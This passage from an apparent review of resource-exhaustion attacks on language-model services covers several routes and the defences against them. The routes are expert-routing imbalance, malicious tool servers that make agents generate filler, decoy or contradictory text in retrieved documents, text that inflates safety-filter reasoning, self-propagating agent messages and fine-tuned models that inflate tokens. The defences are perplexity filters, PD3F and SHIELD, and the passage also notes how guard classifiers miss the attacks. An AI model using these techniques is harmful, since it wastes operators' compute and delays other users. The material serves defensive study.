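Attacks can also delay other users without producing long answers or filling the cache. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many smaller networks called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. Operators often place different experts on different GPUs, an arrangement called expert parallelism. If the router keeps choosing the same experts instead of spreading tokens evenly, the GPUs that hold those experts become overloaded, and the other GPUs must wait for them before the model can continue to its next layer.

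Huang and colleagues found that certain unusual prompts cause this imbalance during prefill. They took 2,048 prompts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens from a collection of real conversations and replaced half or all of them with attack prompts. The table gives TTFT as a multiple of its value with ordinary traffic:

| Model | Attack share | 2 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Half | 1.07 | 1.61 | Not applicable |
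| Mixtral-8x7B | All | 1.23 | 2.48 | Not applicable |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Half | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | All | 1.14 | 1.22 | 2.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Half | 1.01 | 1.07 | Not supported |
| GPT-OSS-120B | All | 1.04 | 1.22 | Not supported |

When attack prompts made up half of a batch, ordinary users in it waited 7% to 65% longer, depending on the model. The paper's headline range, an increase of 20% to 148% on eight GPUs, applies to batches that contain only attack prompts and therefore no ordinary users, although later users may have to wait for such a batch to finish.

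The possible imbalance depends on how the operator has placed the experts. If each token uses k experts and the operator spreads all the experts evenly over N GPUs, with m on each, the busiest GPU can receive at most this multiple of its fair share:

min(k, m) × N / k

Mixtral-8x7B uses two of its eight experts per token. On eight GPUs, each holds one expert, so the worst-case slowdown is 1 × 8 / 2 = 4. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128 experts per token, with 16 on each GPU, so its worst case is 8 × 8 / 8 = 8. The measured slowdowns in the expert layers were smaller, at 2.68 for Mixtral and 1.89 for Qwen3. Attackers cannot choose which experts their prompts reach, and the Qwen3 experts that receive the extra work are usually spread across several GPUs. Time to first token (TTFT) rises even less, because it includes work outside the expert layers.

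Even these moderate delays can matter to a service close to its limits. Huang and colleagues considered a service that normally meets its response-time target for 99% of requests. On eight GPUs, the share of requests that missed the target rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 13.6%.

Huang and colleagues also sent prompts of 20,000 tokens to commercial services. The time to first token was longer for attack prompts than for ordinary prompts of the same length. The lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals for the ratio ranged from 1.5 to 4.7, and some of these ratios are larger than any in the laboratory tests. The researchers do not know the services' hardware, so they cannot confirm that expert imbalance was the cause. They kept the request rate low to avoid disrupting the services and measured only the wait for their own requests, so this test provides no evidence about harm to other customers.

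### Which differences explain the results

Free memory is the most convincing explanation for why long-answer attacks affected users differently in the two tests. The Chatter Attack server had more than five times as much room for cached tokens as the L40S with Qwen3-8B, and only two attacks arrived each minute. Its users could still start new requests almost immediately. In Wang and colleagues' main test, the cache filled and users had to wait for space.

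The batch limit probably explains why LoopLLM had such different effects in Wang and colleagues' two vLLM tests. The model, GPU and attack were the same, but a batch of 16 could not easily fill the memory. Wang and colleagues did not vary the batch limit on its own, though, and the traffic may also have differed. Even with a low limit, enough long requests would occupy all 16 places and leave other users waiting.

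Model size accounts for part of the difference between Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. Gemma's weights take about 24 GB, which leaves roughly 19 GB for everything else, compared with 27 GB for Qwen3-8B. Gemma also took about twice as long to generate each token without an attack, so its requests held memory for longer. But size cannot explain why ExtendAttack caused an average wait of 13.29 seconds on the DeepSeek model and 0.85 seconds on Qwen3-8B, because both have about 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues point to the DeepSeek model's tendency to write out every step of its reasoning, which makes this attack's answers especially long.

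The scheduler also made a large difference. On SGLang, which reserves memory in advance for each request's output, most attacks caused longer waits than on vLLM:

| Model and attack | Mean TTFT on vLLM | Mean TTFT on SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LoopLLM | 1.80 s | 12.65 s |
| Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM | 3.46 s | 267.30 s |
| Gemma3-12B, Engorgio | 0.13 s | 201.03 s |
| DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack | 13.29 s | 57.53 s |

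These advance reservations would explain most of the longer waits, but the Engorgio result on Gemma is harder to explain. Engorgio left TTFT at about 0.1 seconds on the other two models, although SGLang reserves space for their requests too. Wang and colleagues give no SGLang figures for traffic without an attack. The Gemma server may already have been close to overload, in which case the attack caused only part of the 201 seconds.

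The effect of the ordinary workload also remains partly unexplained. When Wang and colleagues replaced the short instructions with longer conversations, the average wait under plain-text Fill and Squeeze on Qwen3-8B fell from 11.05 to 2.57 seconds, while TPOT rose from 194 to 254 milliseconds. They suggest that blocked admission mainly hurts short requests and slow decoding mainly hurts long ones. This fits the Qwen3-8B results but does not explain why the wait hardly changed on the DeepSeek model.

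### More GPUs, real traffic and busy periods

Adding GPUs helped against attacks on memory. Wang and colleagues split one copy of a model across two, four and eight L40S GPUs while keeping the attack strength constant. Delays fell markedly between two GPUs and four, and with eight the attack no longer worked. For Qwen3-8B, eight GPUs would hold about 2.2 million cached tokens, some 12 times as many as one. A stronger attack might still fill that memory, but the attacker would have to pay for many more tokens.

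Expert parallelism had the opposite effect in the RepetitionCurse tests, where adding GPUs made the imbalance worse. When an operator spreads experts over more GPUs, each GPU's even share of the work shrinks, so more of the hardware sits idle when tokens concentrate on a few experts. Huang and colleagues recommend that operators limit the number of GPUs they spread experts over. Operators of mixture-of-experts models therefore have to weigh the extra memory that more GPUs provide against the risk of imbalance.

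Filling the cache is cheaper when a server is busy, because ordinary requests already use part of the memory. If they held 60% of the cache on the L40S, about seven requests of 10,500 tokens would fill the rest, compared with 17 on an empty server. Wang and colleagues recreated three traffic levels from BurstGPT, a log of about 10 million real requests. At busy times, the attacker spent about 40% less for the same effect, and delays to ordinary users became more erratic.

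Wang and colleagues also observed a production service without attacking it. The service ran a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two machines, each with eight H20 GPUs. Cache use stayed below 1.4% in the quietest period but reached 62.6% in the busiest. In the quiet period, no gap between pieces of output exceeded 0.2 seconds. In the busy period, 222 of about 4 million gaps exceeded half a second, and 56 exceeded a full second. But there were 2,954 gaps of more than 0.2 seconds at medium load and 828 at high load. Pauses therefore occur in normal operation and do not increase steadily with load, so a pause alone is poor evidence of an attack.

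No team attacked a production service at a rate that could harm other customers. Most of the tests used one machine, and the largest used four. Wang and colleagues attacked engines with default settings, no input filtering and no per-customer memory quota. They acknowledge that quotas, fair queuing, schedulers that can skip a blocked request, and strict output caps would each weaken their attack. They also did not test models split across several machines, or speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens at once and so changes the timing of output. Huang and colleagues used the default placement of experts, without the load balancer that DeepSeek publishes for moving experts between GPUs. That balancer typically acts about every ten minutes, which would leave time for an attack between adjustments.

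## Experiments with attacks through tools, documents and supplied models

In the experiments above, the attacker sent the resource-heavy requests, so an operator could in principle trace them to an account. When an attack comes through a tool, a document or a supplied model, the logs record only the honest customer whose request triggered it. If the request came through a gateway that uses one account for many customers, the model provider may not be able to identify even that customer. To find the cause, someone has to examine the tool's replies, the documents the model read, or the model itself.

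The victim or the victim's provider pays for the tokens instead of the attacker. But the attacker usually has less control over timing, because nothing happens until somebody uses the tool, reads the document or runs the model.

### Tools that prolong a task

An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling external tools and reading their results before it chooses the next step. Each step is a new generation, so capping the output of one generation does not limit the whole task. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues say agents are exposed to resource exhaustion because there are no comprehensive controls on their resource use.

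In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who runs a tool server. The server connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. It offers the same functions as a legitimate server and eventually returns the same result, but its messages first lead the agent to make several extra calls, each containing a long stretch of filler. Most of the attack's resource use comes from the victim's model generating this filler.

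The researchers ran the attacks in a simulator rather than on real agents. They built it from Qwen-Agent, an open-source agent framework, and replaced live tool data with fixed placeholder results. vLLM served six models on one machine with eight H200 GPUs, with 25 queries running at a time and a cap of 16,384 tokens per generation. The researchers took 261 queries from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two collections of tool-use problems. Each query needed only one tool. The table gives the ToolBench results, and its last column shows how much throughput fell for an ordinary workload running on the same machine.

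| Model | Normal tokens per query | Tokens under attack | Factor | Normal success | Attack success | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 94.6% | 80.5% | 61% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 95.0% | 83.1% | 38% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 90.8% | 81.2% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333 | 86.6% | 78.9% | 45% |
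| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90.4% | 84.3% | 65% |

Normal success is the share of queries that the agent answered correctly. Attack success also requires the long chain of tool calls, so the two columns are not quite comparable. The 14-point gap for Qwen3-32B could come from wrong answers, failed attacks, or both. On Llama-3.3-70B, at least 96.2% of the answers were still correct, so a customer who looked only at the answers would have had little reason to complain. The safety monitors in the study flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked conversations.

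The paper's headline figure is a 658-fold increase in tokens per query, for Mistral Large on BFCL. Under attack, the model produced 57,255 tokens per query, the fewest of any model on either collection. The increase is the largest because a normal query took only 87 tokens.

The attack allowed about six tool calls per query. Six generations at the 16,384-token cap would total 98,304 tokens, and the Llama model used roughly 83% of that. Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to improve the server's wording, but a handwritten version already drew 71,032 tokens from the Llama model, with 88.5% success. The search mattered more on Qwen3-32B, where it raised output from 37,425 tokens to 65,273.

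### What the energy total covers

On Llama-3.3-70B, total energy on ToolBench rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. Zhou and colleagues obtained these totals by adding up each GPU's power over time, but they do not state how many queries a total covers. The possibilities imply very different amounts of energy per output token:

| Queries covered by the total | Normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 J | 139 J |
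| 25, the number running at once | 3.1 J | 5.6 J |
| All 261 | 0.30 J | 0.53 J |

The last row is unlikely. In the measurements by Chung and colleagues described earlier, a model half the size used 0.2 to 0.3 joules per token on a newer GPU in batches of 128. The 70-billion-parameter model here, in batches of 25, should need much more energy per token. The middle row looks the most plausible, but 3,159 watt-hours is too uncertain to quote as the energy of one query. The ratio between the two totals is more reliable, if both cover the same queries.

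Energy rose 561-fold and output tokens 315-fold, so each output token took about 1.8 times as much energy under attack. The KV cache probably explains much of the increase per token. At 81,830 tokens, one conversation's cache takes about 27 GB, and 25 such caches take about 670 GB, compared with 141 GB for the model's weights. Late in the attack, each decode step therefore moved several times as much data as in a normal run, where the cache was almost empty.

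Rereading the conversation may have added to the energy use. After every tool call, the agent sends the whole conversation back to the model as a new prompt. If the six calls were equally long, the model would receive about 286,000 tokens of earlier filler in total, which a count of output tokens would miss. An engine that still holds the earlier cache can avoid most of the recomputation, but the customer may still pay for the input. If input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, with no discount for cached text, the repeated filler would add about 70% to the charge for the output.

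Energy did not always grow faster than output. For Mistral Large on BFCL, energy rose 535-fold while output tokens rose 658-fold. Normal answers there were so short that processing the prompt and the tool's description probably used much of their energy, which raised the normal energy per output token.

### How the tool attack affected other work

KV-cache occupancy peaked at 73.9% on Mistral Large with ToolBench and 66.1% on Llama-3.3-70B with BFCL, compared with less than 1% in normal runs. The Llama figure is about what one would expect. If vLLM used 90% of the memory on eight 141 GB GPUs, loading the weights would leave about 875 GB for the cache. Twenty-five conversations of 77,052 tokens, the BFCL average, would fill about 72% of that.

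The ordinary workload lost about half its throughput, falling from 3,594 to 1,672 tokens per second on Llama-3.3-70B. Slower decode steps and competition for GPU time are more likely causes than requests waiting for memory, because the cache did not fill completely in any of these runs. Zhou and colleagues did not report how long the workload's users waited for a first token.

The experiment also compares a server running 25 very long tasks with one running 25 very short ones, and legitimate long tasks would have slowed the workload too. On a larger service where only a few customers used the malicious tool, the slowdown would be smaller.

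### Decoys and contradictions in documents

Many applications search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can place text in that collection can influence how long the model reasons. OverThink, an attack that Kumar, Roh and colleagues introduced in 2025, plants unrelated reasoning problems in the retrieved text. The model works on these problems before it answers the user's question, and the attack is designed to keep that answer correct.

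Zhou and colleagues reran OverThink on their six models for comparison. Their tasks involved no retrieval, so they put the decoys in the user's query. The rerun therefore measures how the decoys affect resource use and answers, but not how likely a poisoned document is to reach the model.

The effect varied widely across models. On GLM-4.5-Air with ToolBench, average output rose from 634 to 12,580 tokens, about 20-fold. On Qwen3-32B it rose from 638 to 8,743, about 14-fold. On Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason at length before answering, it rose only from 260 to 389 tokens.

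Answer quality is harder to judge because an attack again counted as successful only if it produced both longer reasoning and a correct answer. The success rate was 57.5% on GLM-4.5-Air, which normally answered 95.0% of questions correctly. On Llama it was 99.6%, although output grew by only half, so the test for longer reasoning cannot have been very strict. Zhou and colleagues describe OverThink as preserving correct answers, and their figures support this more clearly for some models than for others.

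The ordinary workload on the same machine usually ran at about the same speed as without the attack, and in some runs it was slightly faster. The largest loss of speed was about 20%. OverThink lengthens one generation per query, and the cap limits that generation to 16,384 tokens, while the tool attack causes repeated long generations within the same task.

*CODE* (2026) describes a test of poisoned retrieval itself. The attacker can alter only the document collection and adds one poisoned text for each question. The text contains contradictions that prolong the model's reasoning, rather than an unrelated puzzle. The experiment covers five commercial reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 200 numerical questions from each of two public question sets. It measures both answer accuracy and the number of reasoning tokens, because customers can more easily notice an attack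 that spoils the answers.

*CODE* measures amplification in two ways, and they can give very different results. Suppose poisoning raises one question from 100 to 2,000 reasoning tokens and another from 2,000 to 4,000. (These figures are invented.)

- The average of the two ratios is (20 + 2) / 2 = 11.
- The ratio of the two totals is 6,000 / 2,100 ≈ 2.9.

The customer's bill rises with the second figure. The first figure weights easy and hard questions equally, so it can be large even when most of the service's work has barely increased.

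A poisoned text also has to appear in the search results to have any effect. An attacker who knows the question can write a text to match it, but one who has to guess what customers will ask would probably reach fewer of them.

### Safety filters

Many agents use a language model as a safety filter, or guardrail. The filter reads each proposed action and the material it is based on, and the agent waits for the filter's decision before acting. A slow filter therefore delays the agent even when the agent's own model is working normally.

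In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that resembles the filter's own form of analysis. The filter treats the text as part of its task and writes a far longer assessment. They developed the text on an open 8-billion-parameter filter and tested it on eight models, including that one. The models' reasoning grew 13- to 63-fold. The paper calls this token amplification, but the measurements are in characters.

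Earlier attacks hardly worked on filters. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, six of them, including OverThink, Engorgio and ReasoningBomb, lengthened the reasoning by at most 20%, while the new attack lengthened it 27.7-fold. According to Zhou and colleagues, a filter usually inspects an unrelated puzzle instead of solving it.

In another test by the same researchers, four worker agents shared one filter. A single poisoned worker occupied the filter for more than 12 minutes. The other workers waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%. The filter handled one check at a time, which made it the single-server queue described in the theory section. With continuous batching, the filter could have processed the other workers' checks alongside the long one, and those workers would probably have waited much less.

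The paper's largest slowdown, 148-fold, comes from one filter call that took 731 seconds instead of about five. The averages were much lower:

| Where the attack text entered | Average increase in filter latency | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 10.3-fold | 106-fold |
| Message from another agent | 8.0-fold | 148-fold |
| Shared memory | 3.3-fold | 28-fold |
| User's instruction | 1.6-fold | 3.4-fold |

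Some coding agents use the same model to choose an action and rate its risk, with no separate filter. Zhou and colleagues tested one such agent, OpenHands, with DeepSeek-V3.2. Attack text raised reasoning tokens an average of 25.9-fold when placed in a project's README file, 11.9-fold in a configuration file and 5.5-fold in code comments. The paper describes a test on 20 programming tasks but also reports results out of three for each location, so it is unclear how many tasks the averages cover.

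They report that the README attack would raise the time spent on safety checks from 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes per task. They appear to have calculated this increase, because 15 actions at 9.2 seconds each take 138 seconds, and multiplying that by 25.9 gives 59.6 minutes. The calculation assumes that time grows in proportion to reasoning tokens. But a normal check produced only about 84 reasoning tokens in its 9.2 seconds, so part of that time probably went on other work that the attack would not multiply.

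The poisoned file also led the model to rate some legitimate actions as medium or high risk, which could block them. The file stays in the project until someone removes it, so it can affect every developer whose agent reads it.

Capping a filter's output, unlike capping an ordinary answer, can force the operator to choose between weakening security and stopping an honest customer's work. If the filter reaches the cap without a verdict, the operator has to let the action through unchecked or block it.

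### Messages that spread between agents

When agents exchange messages, one poisoned text can create work for several of them. *Mobius Injection* (Liang, 2026) describes a message with no built-in stopping point, so agents keep processing it and passing it on. *CORBA* describes a related attack in which harmless-looking instructions keep a group of agents exchanging pointless messages.

Liang and four co-authors tested Mobius Injection on six agent programs, three of them coding agents, with 12 models. The largest reported increases were 51-fold in calls from a single agent and 229-fold in 95th-percentile latency with several agents. These maximums come from different set-ups, so multiplying them or treating either as typical would be wrong. The effect grew faster than the number of poisoned agents. Each agent can look like a separate customer making ordinary calls, so a rate limit on each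 one would not limit their combined load.

### Models trained to run on

An attacker can also tamper with a model before a service starts. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks* (2024) showed that a single poisoned example, submitted through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than a dollar, made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini repeat text up to the limit of 16,000 tokens. Before the poisoning, their outputs were about 500 tokens long.

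Such attacks usually depend on a trigger in the request, and the model behaves normally without it. Their effect on a whole service therefore depends on how many requests contain the trigger. The repeated text is easy to see.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, avoided both limitations. They made models produce ordinary-looking answers from more tokens than necessary. Their attacker is a contractor whom a company hires to fine-tune a model. The contractor delivers a model that uses the extra tokens for nearly every customer, without any trigger.

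### The same text in more tokens

A tokenizer is software that converts text into tokens and back. It encodes text using fixed rules that combine common sequences of letters into larger pieces, so a given text always yields the same standard sequence of tokens. Because decoding only joins the pieces together, many different token sequences can produce the same text.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which the model's answer reads "She is as beautiful as a rainbow." The standard encoding has eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The altered model used 19. It wrote "beautiful", normally a single token, in seven pieces:

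b + e + a + ut + if + u + l

The reader sees no difference, but the GPU has to perform 19 decode steps instead of eight. The researchers measure the excess with a simple ratio:

token inflation = tokens generated / tokens in the standard encoding of the same text

Here it is 19 / 8 ≈ 2.4. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, everyday physical reasoning and science questions:

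| Model | Average token inflation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.46 | 81.9% | 80.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2.23 | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Falcon3-7B | 2.09 | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.99 | 68.7% | 75.4% |

Accuracy fell more in mathematics than on average, dropping from 84.5% to 78.5% for the Llama model. An attacker can push the method only so far before the damage becomes obvious. When Wang and colleagues trained the Llama model to use the smallest possible pieces, inflation reached 4.11, but average accuracy fell to 72.4% and accuracy in mathematics to 58.0%.

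Inflation was higher on prompts similar to those used in training, at about 4.0 for the Llama model. In a vLLM serving test with 50 such prompts, the altered model generated 2.56 times as many tokens as the original and took 2.44 times as long. Its visible answers were 10% shorter on average, so a monitor that checked only for unusually long answers would not have detected the attack.

The serving test also shows why an attack without a trigger can matter more to an operator than one with a larger factor. Wang and colleagues compared FragToken with a version of the 2024 poisoning attack that makes a model repeat itself:

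| Share of requests with the trigger | Repetition attack, time | FragToken, time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.51-fold | 2.44-fold |
| 20% | 2.95-fold | 2.76-fold |
| 10% | 1.88-fold | 2.56-fold |

FragToken needs no trigger, so its inflation factor varies little with the mix of requests. An output cap does little to help, because at an inflation factor of 2.46, a cap of 2,048 tokens allows only as much text as about 830 ordinary tokens, and honest customers' answers would be cut short.

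### Re-encoding the output

The inflation ratio suggests a direct check. The operator would:

1. Record the number of output tokens that the model actually generated.
2. Convert them to text and encode that text again with the standard tokenizer.
3. Divide the first count by the second.

The original models and ordinary fine-tuned versions had average ratios of 1.00 on every benchmark. The altered models' averages ranged from 1.47 for OLMo-2 on mathematics to 2.85 for Llama on science questions. A threshold between 1.00 and 1.47 would have separated the two groups' averages. An attacker could stay below the threshold only by adding fewer tokens, which would also reduce the harm.

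The first count has to come from the serving engine, because a monitoring tool that receives only the finished text would count eight tokens for the rainbow sentence, the same as for an untampered model. An application developer could compare the billed number of output tokens with a fresh count of the text, but only if the tokenizer is public and the bill separates the visible answer from hidden reasoning tokens and other additions.

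Wang and colleagues used the ratio to measure their attack but did not include this check among the five defenses they tested, so its false-alarm rate on live traffic is unknown. Models that haven't been tampered with can occasionally produce non-standard token sequences, and an answer that ends partway through a word or character may not re-encode to the same number of tokens. Averaging over many answers would reduce the effect of such cases. It would also suit this attack, because the inflation comes from the model and affects all its customers.

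## Tests of detectors and usage limits

An operator who wants to stop resource exhaustion has to notice abnormal resource use, trace it to a source, and decide whether anyone intended it. Token counts are enough to notice a 20,000-token answer, but tracing it requires records that connect the request to an account, a document, a tool or a model. Intent is the hardest to establish, because a difficult mathematics problem can produce as long an answer as an attack, and an honest customer may have sent the request that carried the attack. Researchers have mostly tested the narrower question of whether a detector can separate known attack prompts from a set of ordinary ones.

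### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack. A detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. In 100,000 requests:

- 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 999 of them.
- Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

An operator who blocked every flagged request would block more than ten legitimate requests for each attack. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flagged requests to be attacks.

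Operators can learn more from total resource use than from individual requests. Suppose a service receives 100,000 ordinary requests that use 500 tokens each and 100 attack requests that use 50,000 each. The attacks make up 0.1% of requests but use 5 million of the 55 million tokens, or about 9%.

Now suppose these requests came from 1,000 accounts that sent 100 each. If one account sent all the attacks, it used 5 million tokens, while every other account used 50,000. The operator could find it by sorting accounts by total use. If 100 accounts sent one attack each, however, each of them used 99,500 tokens, only about twice the usual total. Honest accounts often differ by more than that. A high total also doesn't prove an attack, because a customer who summarizes long reports every night could have one too.

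Counting alarms per account also helps. In this example, an ordinary account would average one false alarm, while the attacking account would trigger 95 alarms. But false alarms tend to cluster in certain accounts, because a customer whose normal work resembles an attack may trigger one with nearly every request.

### Detectors that read text

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

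PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. A perplexity of 15 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

In *PD3F*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of ordinary prompts and three attacks. AutoDoS, described earlier, uses fluent text, GCG-DoS uses optimized strings that read as gibberish, and P-DoS, the 2024 attack, poisons a model's training data.

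| Prompts | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| AutoDoS | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| GCG-DoS | 5,104 | 843 | 17,212 |
| P-DoS | 249 | 287 | 197 |

A threshold of 100 would separate GCG-DoS and P-DoS from the average ordinary prompt. AutoDoS would pass because its text is more predictable than that of ordinary prompts. Adding a minimum score might catch it, but would probably also flag standard contracts and other formulaic writing.

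*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness. A perplexity filter had an F1 score of 96% to 99% on three attacks that contain gibberish, but only 36.5% on AutoDoS. The F1 score combines the share of attacks a detector catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are real (precision).

The perplexity filter also failed on the malicious tool server from *Beyond Max Tokens*. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among ordinary tool descriptions, which was 39 to 94 depending on the scoring model. The attacks scored 11 to 15. A lower threshold would have flagged some ordinary tools, and the attacks might still have passed.

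Another approach is to have a language model read the prompt or the answer and judge whether it looks like an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on the same three models:

| Attack | Detected from the prompt | Detected from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 100% on every model | 0% to 50% |
| GCG-DoS | 100% on every model | 100% on every model |
| P-DoS | 0% on every model | 100% on every model |

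The two checks complement each other. In P-DoS the fault is in the model, so a harmless-looking prompt can produce a visibly abnormal answer. In AutoDoS the answer is coherent, but the prompt has suspiciously many parts. Ordinary requests apparently passed 98% to 100% of the time. Most of the percentages in this comparison are multiples of ten, which suggests small samples. Checking the finished answer can help the operator find the source, but it comes too late to save the resources that the answer used.

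Zhou and colleagues tested three output monitors against the tool attack, and each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. One monitor asked the model to review its own behaviour. The other two, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, are safety classifiers that judged the full conversation record. All three often flagged OverThink, the decoy-problem attack, however. Zhou and colleagues explain that the monitors missed the tool attack because its long filler looks like a required step in using the tool. Safety classifiers also look mainly for harmful content, and the filler contains none. At 3% detection and 1% false alarms, only about 0.3% of alarms in the earlier example would be real attacks.

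A provider could also compare new prompts with known attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a database of prompts that led to long reasoning. Prompts from the 128-token version of ReasoningBomb resembled one another closely, with similarity scores of 0.69 to 1.00. Liu and colleagues also propose storing the KV cache for these prompts to avoid repeating prefill, but this would save little time. At the speeds given earlier for a 32-billion-parameter model on one A100, reading 128 tokens takes about 0.04 seconds, while generating 17,000 takes nearly 13 minutes. Applying a lower output cap to matching prompts would save far more.

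### PD3F: scoring requests by their resource use

PD3F scores each request after it finishes, then uses the score to decide how soon to serve that user again and how long the next answer may be. The scoring works as follows:

1. Record the running time T, peak GPU memory M, peak GPU utilization G, input length L_in and output length L_out.
2. Calculate a consumption index, I_c. This is the length of the vector (T, G, L_out) divided by the length of the same vector for the average past ordinary request. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
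3. Calculate a tendency index, I_t, from (T, M, L_in, L_out). Subtract the mean of the four values from each, do the same for the ordinary average, and take the cosine similarity of the results. This compares the pattern of resource use regardless of its size. Identical patterns score 1 and opposite ones −1.
4. Set a normal range for each index. If Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles for past ordinary requests, the range runs from Q1 − λ(Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + λ(Q3 − Q1), where the operator chooses λ.

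For example, suppose an average request takes 7 seconds at 95% GPU utilization and produces 200 tokens, while an attack takes 143 seconds at 98% and produces 4,096. (The figures are invented.) The consumption index is

I_c = √(143² + 98² + 4,096²) / √(7² + 95² + 200²) ≈ 18.5

Output alone rose 20.5-fold, so the index mostly reflects output length. The formula does not put seconds, percentages and tokens on a common scale, and the token count is by far the largest number.

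The scheduler serves the users with the highest reputation scores first. A request with both indexes in the normal range raises the user's score by γ/I_c, where γ is a constant the operator sets. One abnormal index lowers it by γ, and two lower it by γ × I_c. Users who have waited a long time recover at most γ per round, so the attacker in the example would need at least 19 rounds to regain the 18.5γ they lost.

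The score also sets a soft output cap:

L_u = L_min + (S_u / S_initial) × (L_max − L_min)

S_u is the user's current score and L_min is twice the average output length. If the average output is 200 tokens and the maximum is 4,096, a user at half the initial score would have a soft cap of 2,248 tokens. Past the soft cap, PD3F raises the probability of the end token instead of cutting the answer off. In tests with a soft cap of 1,000 tokens, answers produced under attack ended at around 1,000 tokens.

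Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters:

| Attack | Attacks detected, average | False alarms as a share of all alarms, average | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 98% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| GCG-DoS | 100% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| P-DoS | 100% | 1.3% | 6.6% |

The paper uses "FPR" for the share of alarms that are false, which depends on how common attacks are. The term usually means the share of ordinary requests that a detector flags. The throughput figures imply that the main test used 50 ordinary requests and 10 attacks. If the detection test used the same mix, the highest FPR means that PD3F flagged about 1.4% of ordinary requests. At that rate, with one attack per 1,000 requests, about 93% of its alarms would be false.

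Some of the detection figures also conflict. For AutoDoS on Qwen 7B, recall and precision are both 1.00, so the F1 score should also be 1.00, but the reported score is 0.95.

The ordinary requests came from sets of school mathematics, multiple-choice and short programming questions, which made them easy to tell apart from attacks. Zhang and colleagues define two categories for legitimate requests with unusually long outputs, but report that no request in the experiment fell into either. Nearly every request with high resource use was therefore an attack, and a simple threshold on output length might have worked almost as well.

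PD3F greatly increased the number of ordinary requests completed during an attack. Under AutoDoS, throughput for ordinary users was nearly 500% higher than with first-come, first-served scheduling and about 200% higher than with turn-taking. On Llama 8B, replacing PD3F's reputation scheduler with turn-taking cut ordinary throughput from 1.71 to 0.82 requests per minute. Removing the soft cap raised the total time for all requests from 5,468 to 12,776 seconds.

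These tests ran one request at a time, so a single long answer delayed all the requests waiting behind it. With continuous batching, the gain would probably be smaller. The hardware readings would also be harder to use, because peak memory and utilization describe the whole GPU rather than a single request. Input length, output length and running time would still be available for each request, but running time would also rise whenever the server was busy.

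Zhang and colleagues say that PD3F preserves normal performance when there is no attack. On five models, the total time ranged from 20% shorter to 5% longer than with first-come, first-served scheduling. On Llama 70B it was 67% longer, rising from 4,750 to 7,916 seconds. Reordering requests should not change their total time when the server runs them one by one, so random variation in answer length or the soft cap probably caused the differences. Average accuracy rose from 62% to 72% on one model and fell by four points on two others, but chance could explain much of these changes because each set had only 100 questions.

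PD3F needs the final running time and output length, so the first attack from a new account runs before any penalty applies. Sivaroopan and colleagues object that attackers can use many accounts, and that detecting an attack from one user does not stop others from sending the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio of attackers to ordinary users but did not test attackers who adapted to the scoring.

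### SHIELD: learning from missed attacks

SHIELD, a system of several language-model agents, checks a prompt before the model answers it. It is designed to recognize the same attack when it comes from a different user, a problem PD3F does not solve. Its tests cover attacks in prompts, but not malicious tools or tampered models.

The prompt passes through up to three checks:

1. Compare its meaning with a database of known attacks, which initially holds 15 examples of each type.
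2. Search it for exact fragments of known attacks.
3. Ask a separate 20-billion-parameter language model whether it looks like an attack.

If an attack gets through and the target model produces an abnormally long answer, a second agent tests parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the model, finds the part that caused the long answer, and adds it to the database. For a new type of attack, another agent rewrites the third check's instructions. The new instructions raised the F1 score by about 30 percentage points on EOGen, an attack that mixes meaningful text with gibberish.

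The comparison used Llama 2 as the target model. The general-purpose language-model filter in the table reads prompts without SHIELD's database of examples.

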